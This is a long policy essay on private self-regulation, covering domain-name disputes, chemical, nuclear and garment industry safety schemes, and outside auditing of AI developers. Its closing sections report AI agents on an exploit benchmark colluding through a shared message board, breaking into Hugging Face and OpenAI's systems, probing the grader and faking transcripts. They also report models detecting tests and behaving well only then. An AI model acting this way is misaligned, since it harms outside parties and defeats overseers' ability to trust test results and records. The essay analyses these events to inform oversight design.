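A trademark owner who complains about a domain name today chooses one of five dispute providers that ICANN has approved. The owner must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no right or legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered it and is using it in bad faith. The provider asks the registrar to lock the name so that the holder can't transfer it, and gives the holder 20 days to reply. It then appoints one panellist, or three if either side asks. The panel has 14 days to decide, and it can only cancel the name, transfer it or leave it alone, so it can't award damages.

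Sallen had put passages from the Bible on his site, but the panel found against him and ordered the transfer. After such an order, the registrar waits ten business days. If the holder files a lawsuit in that time, the registrar leaves the name where it is. Otherwise it transfers the name by editing its records. The winner doesn't have to ask a court to enforce the order, as the winner of an ordinary arbitration sometimes must. Sallen sued in the American courts, and in 2001 a federal appeals court held that a judge could decide independently whether he had broken the law and, if he had not, order the return of the name.

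A lawsuit is the only way to appeal, since WIPO considered an internal appeal in 1999 but did not adopt it. Adjibi and colleagues put the average cost of a complaint at $1,720 without a lawyer and $4,592 with one. Legal fees of around $100,000 are common when a case goes on to a US federal court, and a large company can afford them more easily than the florist can.

The policy protects trademark owners even if they have no contract with ICANN. Elizabeth Thornburg, a law professor whom Hornle quotes, called it a private system "for the benefit of non-contracting parties". This matters for AI because it shows that a private regime can shield outsiders from its members' customers. But these outsiders were organised companies with lawyers, and governments had supported them.

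### Do the panels favour trademark owners?

Coordination Center for TLD RU's *WIPO Arbitration sets new record for domain name cases* reports that WIPO handled 6,282 disputes in 2025, including some under the separate policies of country-code domains. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that the other four providers made about 44% of the decisions published that year. Complainants nearly always win. GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) reports that panels ordered the transfer of 94.2% of the names they ruled on in the second quarter of 2025.

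In *Fair.com?* (2001), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist made the best-known case that the system was biased towards trademark owners. He reviewed all 3,094 decisions up to July 2001 and argued that because trademark owners choose the provider, providers have a reason to please them. Complainants won 83% of the cases in which the provider picked a single panellist, and 60% of those with three panellists, where the parties have a say in who sits. Geist also reported that six people had decided 53% of the single-panellist cases at one provider, the National Arbitration Forum, and that complainants won 94% of those. In 2010 he publicised an update by the lawyer Zak Muscovitch, which found that one panellist had handled nearly a tenth of the Forum's almost 10,000 cases.

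An earlier study by Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, supported the same conclusion. Complainants won 67.5% of the time at WIPO and 71.5% at the Forum, which together had 92% of the market. They won 44.2% of the time at a third provider, eResolution, which had 7% of the market and closed in 2001.

A reply for the International Trademark Association in 2002 argued that Geist had compared unlike cases. Many registrants never answer a complaint, and those who don't nearly always lose. A registrant who asks for three panellists has responded, and probably has a decent defence. Hornle adds that a high success rate for complainants proves nothing unless we know how many registrants were cybersquatters. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO panelist selection numbers are very different from National Arbitration Forum. Why?* reports WIPO's response that it assigns panellists by language,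 nationality, experience and availability.

Adjibi and colleagues have much better data, from 90,153 decisions between 1999 and 2024. With a single panellist, complainants won more than 70% of cases even when the registrant took part, at every provider but the smallest. With three panellists and an active registrant, complainants mostly won fewer than half. So registrants who fail to answer don't explain the whole gap. It could still arise because registrants ask for three panellists when they have a strong case, which is how Adjibi and colleagues interpret it.

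Adjibi and colleagues also looked at the lawyers, who file far more cases than any single trademark owner. Of 291 law firms and agents that kept switching between providers, 169 were more likely to choose a provider where they had recently done well. Adding the firms that left a provider straight after losing there, they conclude that choice of forum may have affected 26,977 disputes, or about 30% of the total. That is an upper limit, since it counts every case these firms filed. The average correlation was also modest (0.35), and a lawyer may return to a provider because its practices are familiar. The study gives good evidence that lawyers shop around, but little that panellists change their rulings to attract them. It found only nine disputes in which a panellist's law firm later represented the winning or losing complainant.

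A simple remedy would be to assign cases at random, as Adjibi and colleagues suggest, instead of letting complainants choose who hears them. They point out that FINRA, the brokers' regulator, already uses an automated system to help select its arbitrators. Letting AI developers choose their own safety auditors creates the same temptation for auditors to favor whoever picks them, and it would be easier to remove before a market in lenient auditors develops.

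Reform at ICANN has been very slow. Its review of trademark protections other than the UDRP took more than four years and ended in 2020, and ICANN had not carried out all the recommendations five years later. The review of the UDRP had not begun in December 2025, when WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain-name investors, published their own proposals. They think the policy works well and needs only modest changes. Corwin (2026) objects that ICANN should treat their report as one contribution, not a blueprint, because a policy has to come from ICANN's own consensus process to be legitimate. He is probably right about legitimacy, but a consensus process that leaves its main rules almost unchanged for 25 years would be far too slow for AI.

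### Three decisions under pressure

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit that owns Public Interest Registry, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Under the registry's contract, the sale needed ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. Charities were alarmed, partly because ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices a few months earlier, after receiving more than 3,000 public comments against the change and six in favour.

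California's attorney general supervises charities registered in the state, including ICANN. On 15 April 2020, the attorney general told ICANN that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and promised to take whatever further action was necessary (Becerra, 2020, *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*). ICANN refused consent to the takeover on 30 April. According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the board objected that the deal would have loaded the registry with $360 million of debt that did nothing for .org's users, and that a council proposed to protect those users would have depended on the new owners for its membership. The board also did not want to police the owners' promises. It called the attorney general's letter one factor that "does not alone determine or require this outcome".

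That may be true, because ICANN had been asking the registry hard questions since December, before the attorney general got involved. But a board that had just received such a letter from the official who could take it to court was not choosing freely. According to Digital Watch's *The .org controversy*, the Internet Society complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator it was never meant to be. The federal government had given up its oversight of ICANN in 2016, but California had not, and California's pressure probably helped millions of outsiders in this case.

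Amazon, the retailer, applied for the .amazon ending in 2012, and Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to their region. ICANN's committee of governments advised refusal in 2013, after the United States stopped opposing that advice, and ICANN's board turned Amazon down the next year. In 2017 an independent panel ruled by two to one that the board had broken its bylaws by deferring to the governments without checking for itself whether they had a good reason. Talks between Amazon and the eight countries of the region produced no agreement. The board approved the application in 2019, and the ending went live in 2020. The review process worked in the sense that a private tribunal made ICANN reconsider a decision that governments wanted, though it took a company with Amazon's money and patience to pursue the case that far.

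Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru and the other Russian domain endings. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN's mission did not extend to punishing parts of the internet, "regardless of the provocations", and that it had no power to revoke the endings alone.

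ICANN's refusal to remove .ru is weaker proof of its neutrality than is often claimed. Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, and the United States, which has plenty, did not publicly press for removal. Removing .ru would also have hurt ICANN. A 2019 Russian law had already provided for a national substitute for the domain name system, and other governments that feared the same treatment might have built their own. The power to exclude is useful against a registrar, which has nowhere else to go, but using it against a large state could break up the single list from which that power comes.

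American courts have considered a request similar to Fedorov's. Victims of terrorist attacks who had won damages from Iran tried to seize the country's internet domain, .ir, as payment. ICANN opposed them, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused the seizure, partly to protect everyone else who depended on the domain name system.

### The critics and ICANN's defence

In 2000, Michael Froomkin, an American law professor, argued that the US government had used ICANN to get around the law that normally holds officials to account. If ICANN makes policy on the government's behalf, he argued, it should follow the procedures that bind government agencies, such as giving notice and allowing challenges in court. If it is truly private, the government had unconstitutionally given public power to a private group.

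ICANN's lawyers answered that it coordinated a technical resource by consensus and contract and used no governmental power. Edward Brunet instead defended the arrangement as a deliberate political choice to privatise, which the government's ordinary power to sign contracts allowed (article summarised in Lewis & Clark Law School, 2002). Most of Froomkin's constitutional argument no longer applied after the federal contract ended in 2016. His practical worry remains, because a registrant who thinks an ICANN policy unfair still has no legislature to complain to.

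In *Ruling the Root* (2002), Mueller criticises how ICANN uses its control of the root. Whoever controls a bottleneck can attach conditions to its use, and trademark owners persuaded ICANN to attach theirs. A body founded to keep a list in order thus came to regulate who may use which words. *Success by Default*, an early study of the disputes, found that 18% of complaints relied on unregistered trademarks, and that a registrant's ability to mount a defence affected the outcome more than anything else. In the system's favour, WIPO and ICA point out that panels have dismissed some 7,000 complaints at WIPO, and that most parties would otherwise face lawsuits in several countries at once. This argument is strong for victims of fraud, but weaker for registrants with an honest claim who lack the money or knowledge to answer within 20 days.

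### The United Nations and the new endings

Some governments have wanted to put internet names under the United Nations since its World Summit on the Information Society, held in two stages in 2003 and 2005. The summit's 20-year review ended on 17 December 2025, and the General Assembly adopted the outcome without a vote. The outcome made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion meeting with no power to make rules, a permanent UN body. Some developing countries and China had sought a separate forum for governments alone, but they got a governmental track inside the existing one.

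The outcome leaves ICANN's powers unchanged, but after two decades states still tolerate ICANN without endorsing it. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that Mueller helped found, was disappointed because the text does not acknowledge that private bodies already make public policy for internet names, or that the United States gave up its special role in 2016. The text also revives an old call for "enhanced cooperation" among governments, a vague phrase that previous working groups failed to make concrete.

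Meanwhile, ICANN took applications for new top-level domains from 30 April to 12 August 2026, its first general round since 2012. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) counted 1,615 applications in October from 481 applicants, of whom 198 were in North America, nine in Latin America and the Caribbean, and seven in Africa. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reports that the number had fallen to 1,610 by November, with evaluation under way and deadlines running into March 2027. Each successful applicant will sign ICANN's contract and come under its dispute policy. Companies and governments can object first, so another dispute like the one over .amazon may well follow.

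### A narrow job

ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate website content. It has mostly kept to this, even though deleting a name quickly makes a site hard to find, and governments and copyright owners would like it done more often. The nearest ICANN has come to policing conduct is an April 2024 contract change, which registries and registrars voted for, that obliges them to act against names used for phishing, malware and similar technical abuse.

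Registrars can accept these rules because they lose little by complying. A registrar that hands over a disputed name loses one customer's annual fee, while one that refuses could lose its whole business. A frontier developer told to withhold a model would have billions of dollars at stake, and it's not clear that anyone, whether a chip supplier or a cloud company, could cut it off as ICANN can cut off a registrar. An AI safety body also couldn't avoid trouble by ignoring what companies do with the technology, since it would have to judge exactly that.

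## Have private rules restrained dangerous industries?

The regimes for trade, sport and internet names mostly settle disputes among participants, so they offer little guidance on third-party harm, the main worry with frontier AI. Industries whose mistakes can kill people who had no say in them, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant, offer better evidence. The chemical, nuclear power and garment industries have all tried private safety rules, each after a disaster.

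### Chemicals

On 3 December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. American polls showed that hardly anyone distinguished one chemical company from another, apart from people living within a few miles of a plant. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

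In 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contain more than 100 practices covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and relations with local residents. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes told companies what procedures to have but not what results to reach. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without naming an amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

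King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme made plants cleaner, using a federal register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect.

To compare plants, they weighted each chemical by how small a spill triggers emergency reporting, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release that year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount. A company counted as improving if the average score of its plants fell from one year to the next.

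Members of the programme improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but that gap was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, and without the comparison with non-members, people could easily have credited the programme with that reduction.

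King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined because membership made careless firms look the same to the public as careful ones. Alternatively, members may have reported their releases more fully than other companies, or made the cheap improvements earlier.

The results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second statistical method gave a reduction of 0.66 a year per 100 plants, or roughly 15% from the same starting point. Both methods found a reduction, but its size is very uncertain. A plausible reason for the contrast with emissions is that an explosion wrecks the company's equipment and injures its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the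 neighbours.

From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required members to obtain certification from outside auditors. Critics had asked for such checks, but two studies detected no benefit from them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with others in a sample of 821 between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Accidents are rare, so the second study might have missed a modest improvement.

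The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Under the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification*, they confirm that a company has a system for planning, checking and correcting its work on safety and the environment. A company can pass with good paperwork and still release as much pollution as before. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2025* (2025) reports audits at nearly 1,200 sites and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but gives no comparable figure for non-members. Abroad the rules are looser in one sense, because practices may differ among the 53 countries listed in Dow's *Responsible Care*.

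Responsible Care did help the companies themselves. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the following five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, and afterwards the loss was negligible. They looked for signs that investors had simply forgotten Bhopal and found none. They think the programme helped members reassure the public quickly when something went wrong.

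If accidents became rarer, investors had some reason to be calmer. But the industry recovered its reputation even though the trade association's members cut pollution no faster than non-members. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by improving public perception without fixing the underlying problem. A standards body for AI could protect developers in the same way.

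### Nuclear power

American electricity companies had faced a similar threat five years before Bhopal. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and utility share prices fell across the industry. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman explained the motive as "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", since a second accident at any plant might close them all. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of what followed, Joseph Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

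Unlike brokers, who must join FINRA, utilities have no legal duty to join INPO, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 people on loan from the industry, according to an interview with one of its executives, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026). They monitor operating data from every plant and give the weaker ones more attention. A team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews have traditionally used 18 to 25 specialists, while a lighter visit midway between full reviews may need only four people, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote. The visitors watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. At the end they score the plant from 1 to 5 and present the results to the utility's chief executive in person.

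The chief executives then have to face each other. Claims Journal (2010) reported that they met several times a year and that none could skip the meeting about plant evaluations. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two Michigan reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. INPO keeps its evaluations private, so public shame plays no part. Money plays some part. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the evaluations also went to an insurer the utilities had set up to cover damage to their plants and the cost of replacement power.

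INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can do both and keeps its own inspectors at every site. These inspectors must read INPO's reports, but they may not take copies or use them as grounds for regulatory action. In serious cases INPO can also go to the NRC, and King and Lenox (2000) counted two occasions when it had.

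INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had much more effect once the regulator had shut the plant down and it was no longer earning money. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had done too little about it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

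Private inspection also had drawbacks for the public. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of special inspection, from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. GAO also found about a dozen cases over two years in which the NRC decided against issuing a public warning because INPO had already warned the utilities in private. INPO argued that publishing its evaluations would make plant staff less candid and their employers more defensive. That is probably true, but the secrecy meant that people living near the plants knew less about the risks than they would have without INPO. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its warnings even when INPO had already warned the utilities.

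In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed it. Safety equipment had also failed at the plant in the mid-1980s, not long after an inspection that concentrated on management, and the NRC had responded by sending inspectors to examine the hardware itself.

After 1979, American reactors had fewer unplanned shutdowns and their safety systems failed less often. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules in the same years, and operators gained experience.

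Much of what INPO asked for also paid for itself. Jeff Place, the executive Gallier interviewed, told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A utility that maintains its pumps well is safer and sells more electricity. An AI developer that holds back a finished model gets no comparable saving.

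King and Lenox, comparing INPO with Responsible Care, mention another advantage the utilities had. Regulation had reduced competition between the utilities, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. The companies now designing small reactors do compete, and many of them are start-ups. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. Place told Gallier that INPO was drafting confidentiality agreements so that developers could talk to it without giving away their designs.

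A start-up has no fleet of old reactors to protect, so it feels less threatened by other companies' accidents, although its own accident could still close everyone else's plants. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, which its chairman justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends on a strict regulator, fewer inspections could weaken it.

### The international version

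The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) applies INPO's method across borders, sending teams of engineers from other companies to review plants and keeping the results confidential. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the explosion at Chernobyl, and nearly all the world's commercial nuclear plants now take part. Its Atlanta office works so closely with INPO that Place describes the work at a South African plant as exactly the same as at one in Illinois.

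Elsewhere WANO has been weaker. It is younger than INPO and has different resources, and INPO is still helping it adopt the kind of continuous monitoring that American plants already have. It also has no single regulator behind it. An American utility that gets a bad review has a regulator that has closed plants before, but some other countries' regulators have been much closer to the companies they supervise. Japan's was one of them when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. The plant's owner, Tepco, was a WANO member, but reviewers at the time concentrated on how staff ran a plant and paid little attention to whether its design could survive a disaster. Afterwards the members agreed to more frequent reviews, with more attention to emergency planning and some aspects of design.

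WANO has at least kept operating through political conflict. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several utilities left WANO's Moscow centre for the one in Paris. WANO is now setting up another centre in Shanghai.

### Garments

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered staff back to work. Auditors working for Western buyers had visited factories in the building, but their checklists did not cover structural safety. In September 2012, a fire in Pakistan had killed more than 250 workers at a factory that had received a respected safety and labour certificate weeks earlier.

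Within a month of the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, most of them European, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. It was a contract, so the unions could enforce it. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair.

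Each brand that signed the Accord paid towards the inspections in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. It had to make its suppliers admit the Accord's engineers and carry out the repairs they ordered, and stop buying from any that refused. A factory that ignored the engineers risked losing all its Accord customers at once. Brands also had to agree to commercial terms that let suppliers pay for the repairs. The Accord published its inspection reports, so workers and journalists could see what was wrong with a particular factory.

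The engineers found more than 80,000 hazards in their first inspections of about 1,100 factories, including locked fire exits, bad wiring and overloaded columns. By the time the first agreement ended in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of these hazards, although most still had work to finish. Many had missed their original deadlines by years.

In 2016 the unions used their right to enforce the contract and took two brands to arbitration at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, claiming that the brands had not made suppliers meet repair deadlines or ensured the suppliers could afford the repairs. The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that they could hear the claims. Both brands then settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs at more than 150 factories. If the unions had won, they could have enforced the award in the brands' home courts under the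 New York Convention. Because the cases were confidential, the public never learned which brands were involved.

A rival scheme without union signatories makes it harder to credit all of this progress to the unions' legal rights. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in 2013. It also ran for five years, and reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Alliance covered fewer factories and counted its own results, and some factories supplied members of both schemes. But pressure from large customers, combined with building inspections, may have caused much of the improvement under both schemes.

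The Accord also depended on the Bangladeshi state's consent. Factory owners and the government resented foreign control, and the country's courts ordered the Accord to leave. After a settlement in 2019, a new council of factory owners, brands and unions took over its work in Bangladesh in 2020. The brands and unions signed a new International Accord in 2021, extended it to Pakistan, and renewed it in 2023. None of these agreements covers workshops that do not supply a signatory, or other industries. The Accord had no power to inspect a juice factory near Dhaka where a fire killed more than 50 people in 2021.

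### What the better regimes had in common

| Regime | What inspectors examined | Who could make a member act | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Nothing; companies assessed themselves | The association, which expelled nobody | Pollution fell no faster than elsewhere; accidents probably fell |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Management systems | The association | No detectable effect from certification |
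| INPO | Plants, crews and managers | A federal regulator, with pressure from peers and an insurer | Far fewer shutdowns, but no non-members to compare |
| WANO | Plants, crews and managers | National regulators of varying strength | Mostly confidential |
| Bangladesh Accord | Wiring, exits and building structure | Unions, through arbitration; brands, by dropping suppliers | About 85% of the first hazards fixed in five years |

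The risk that one company's accident will hurt its whole industry seems to explain why companies form private rule-making bodies better than it explains whether those bodies work. Chemical companies and nuclear utilities both feared suffering for the mistakes of others in their industry. But the public could see a reactor accident more easily than a company's slow progress on pollution, and the chemical industry found that it could ease this fear by communicating better.

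Outside inspection was not enough either, as the certification studies show. It seems to have done more when inspectors examined the hazard itself and somebody outside the industry could act on what they found. At Peach Bottom that was the regulator, and in Bangladesh it was the unions, which represented the people who would die if a building collapsed. Nobody had a similar right to act for people living beside an American chemical plant. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which describes King's research, similarly concludes that effective programmes rely on the threat of regulation or on pressure from campaigners, usually with outside checks on compliance.

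This evidence is a weak basis for predictions about AI. Comparing three industries can't separate the effects of a regulator, an insurer, a small membership and a lack of competition, because INPO had all four. The measures of success also differ, since repaired fire doors are much easier to count than accidents that did not happen. The strongest findings come from changes within a single regime, such as the failure of certification to reduce emissions after 2005 or the settlements that followed the arbitrators' ruling in 2017. King and Lenox describe their study of thousands of plants as a single case.

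AI developers resemble the chemical companies more than the utilities in the ways that seem to matter. They compete hard and guard their methods, and no public inspector works permanently in their offices. A contract like the Accord might provide some of the missing enforcement if someone signed it on behalf of the people at risk. The nuclear, chemical and garment companies accepted their rules only after disasters frightened them, so we cannot tell from their experience whether rivals would agree to expensive inspections before a disaster.

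## Could outsiders tell whether a developer was keeping the rules?

Factory and reactor inspectors can look at the hazard itself, but most of the hazard at an AI company is inside computers that only the company can access. To check whether a developer was following a safety rule, an outsider would probably need to see its training runs, tests for dangerous abilities, security for model weights, internal use of unreleased models, and incidents.

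### What a checker would need to see

Outsiders could not police a limit on training runs by satellite alone, because the images show the data centres that frontier models need but not what the computers are doing. The size of a run is also a poor guide to the result. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer. California's law uses that number to define a frontier model, although it also counts later fine-tuning. An auditor who could read the records of which jobs ran on which chips could confirm that a large run had stopped, but would have to judge whether a string of smaller experiments broke a promise to pause.

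Anyone can test a released model by paying to use it. Outsiders need the company's help to test a model before release, or without the filters that block dangerous requests. Even then, a model that fails to do something dangerous in a test may still be able to do it, because the tester may have asked badly or the model may have performed below its ability. Measuring whether a model would try to escape human control is harder still. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for this, and worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse".

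Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company guards its weights. An auditor with inside access could check who is able to copy the files and test the defenses by trying to steal them. But no test can prove that the weights haven't already been stolen, since a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. Inspectors' access also gives attackers another possible route to the weights. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and that attackers, possibly the same ones, probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

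Companies can use their newest models for their own research long before the public hears of them. Three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, became known in December only because the company put them on a chart. METR has had some access to this internal use. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found, according to AP (2026), that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

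Incidents become public when they harm someone outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Those that stay inside a company leave traces only in its logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log all such incidents, and independent researchers to investigate the worst or at least review the company's own findings.

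### When a model knows it is being tested

Unlike a urine sample, a model can often detect that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew which test they were taking and had read the paper that described it. They chose their actions partly by guessing what an automated grader would detect.

This makes a good result much weaker evidence than a bad one. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 9% (0.1 divided by 1.1). Now suppose a dangerous model detects the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It then passes 82% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance only to 45% (0.82 divided by 1.82). A failure would still show that the model is dangerous, because a safe one never fails.

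Training can cause the same problem without any deliberate deception by the model. Cotra points out that companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work or study records of real use, though studying those records again requires access.

### Who checks in 2026

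The US government tests models through CAISI, its centre for AI standards. In August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. In 2025 it also tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This required no agreement because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI can examine them more freely than closed American models.

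METR has received the deepest access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic linked the announcement to the Joint Commitment's promise of outside auditors.

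California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also relies on government. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the law gives public bodies powers to verify what companies disclose. The report's list of what California still has to do suggests that verification lags behind disclosure. The state needs to add people who can evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and plan for AI that can do AI research by itself.

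Few people can do this work, and they move between employers, so a standards body would have trouble finding experts with no ties to the companies it inspects. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though these moves don't discredit the report.

### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examines the July break-in, is the most detailed public example of outside checking. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each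 other messages in a shared software store.

OpenAI could have declined an outside inquiry but chose to have one. It agreed terms on 29 July with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides settled on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The inquiry did not cover similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

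The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They talked in some depth with nine researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves.

The extra visits gave the investigators much more complete data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, or records of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check that this set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. The agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Auditors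 could use this method elsewhere, since a company that wanted to hide something would have to alter two sets of records consistently.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. They already had a way to compute the flags, but they believed the grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, a check that OpenAI did not run.

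That mistaken belief led the agents to tamper with the evidence. Some learned to make the transcript show one command while they ran another, and roughly 7% of transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, but the researchers could not rule out having missed better ones. Russia's laboratory also defeated testers by replacing the sample, though the athletes did not do it themselves. The agents did not disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the grader would not read it. For now, a model's written reasoning may therefore be the best evidence an inspector can get.

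Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

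### The dispute over what to measure

A rule that slows development needs a measure of how far development has gone. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Developers would agree on limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

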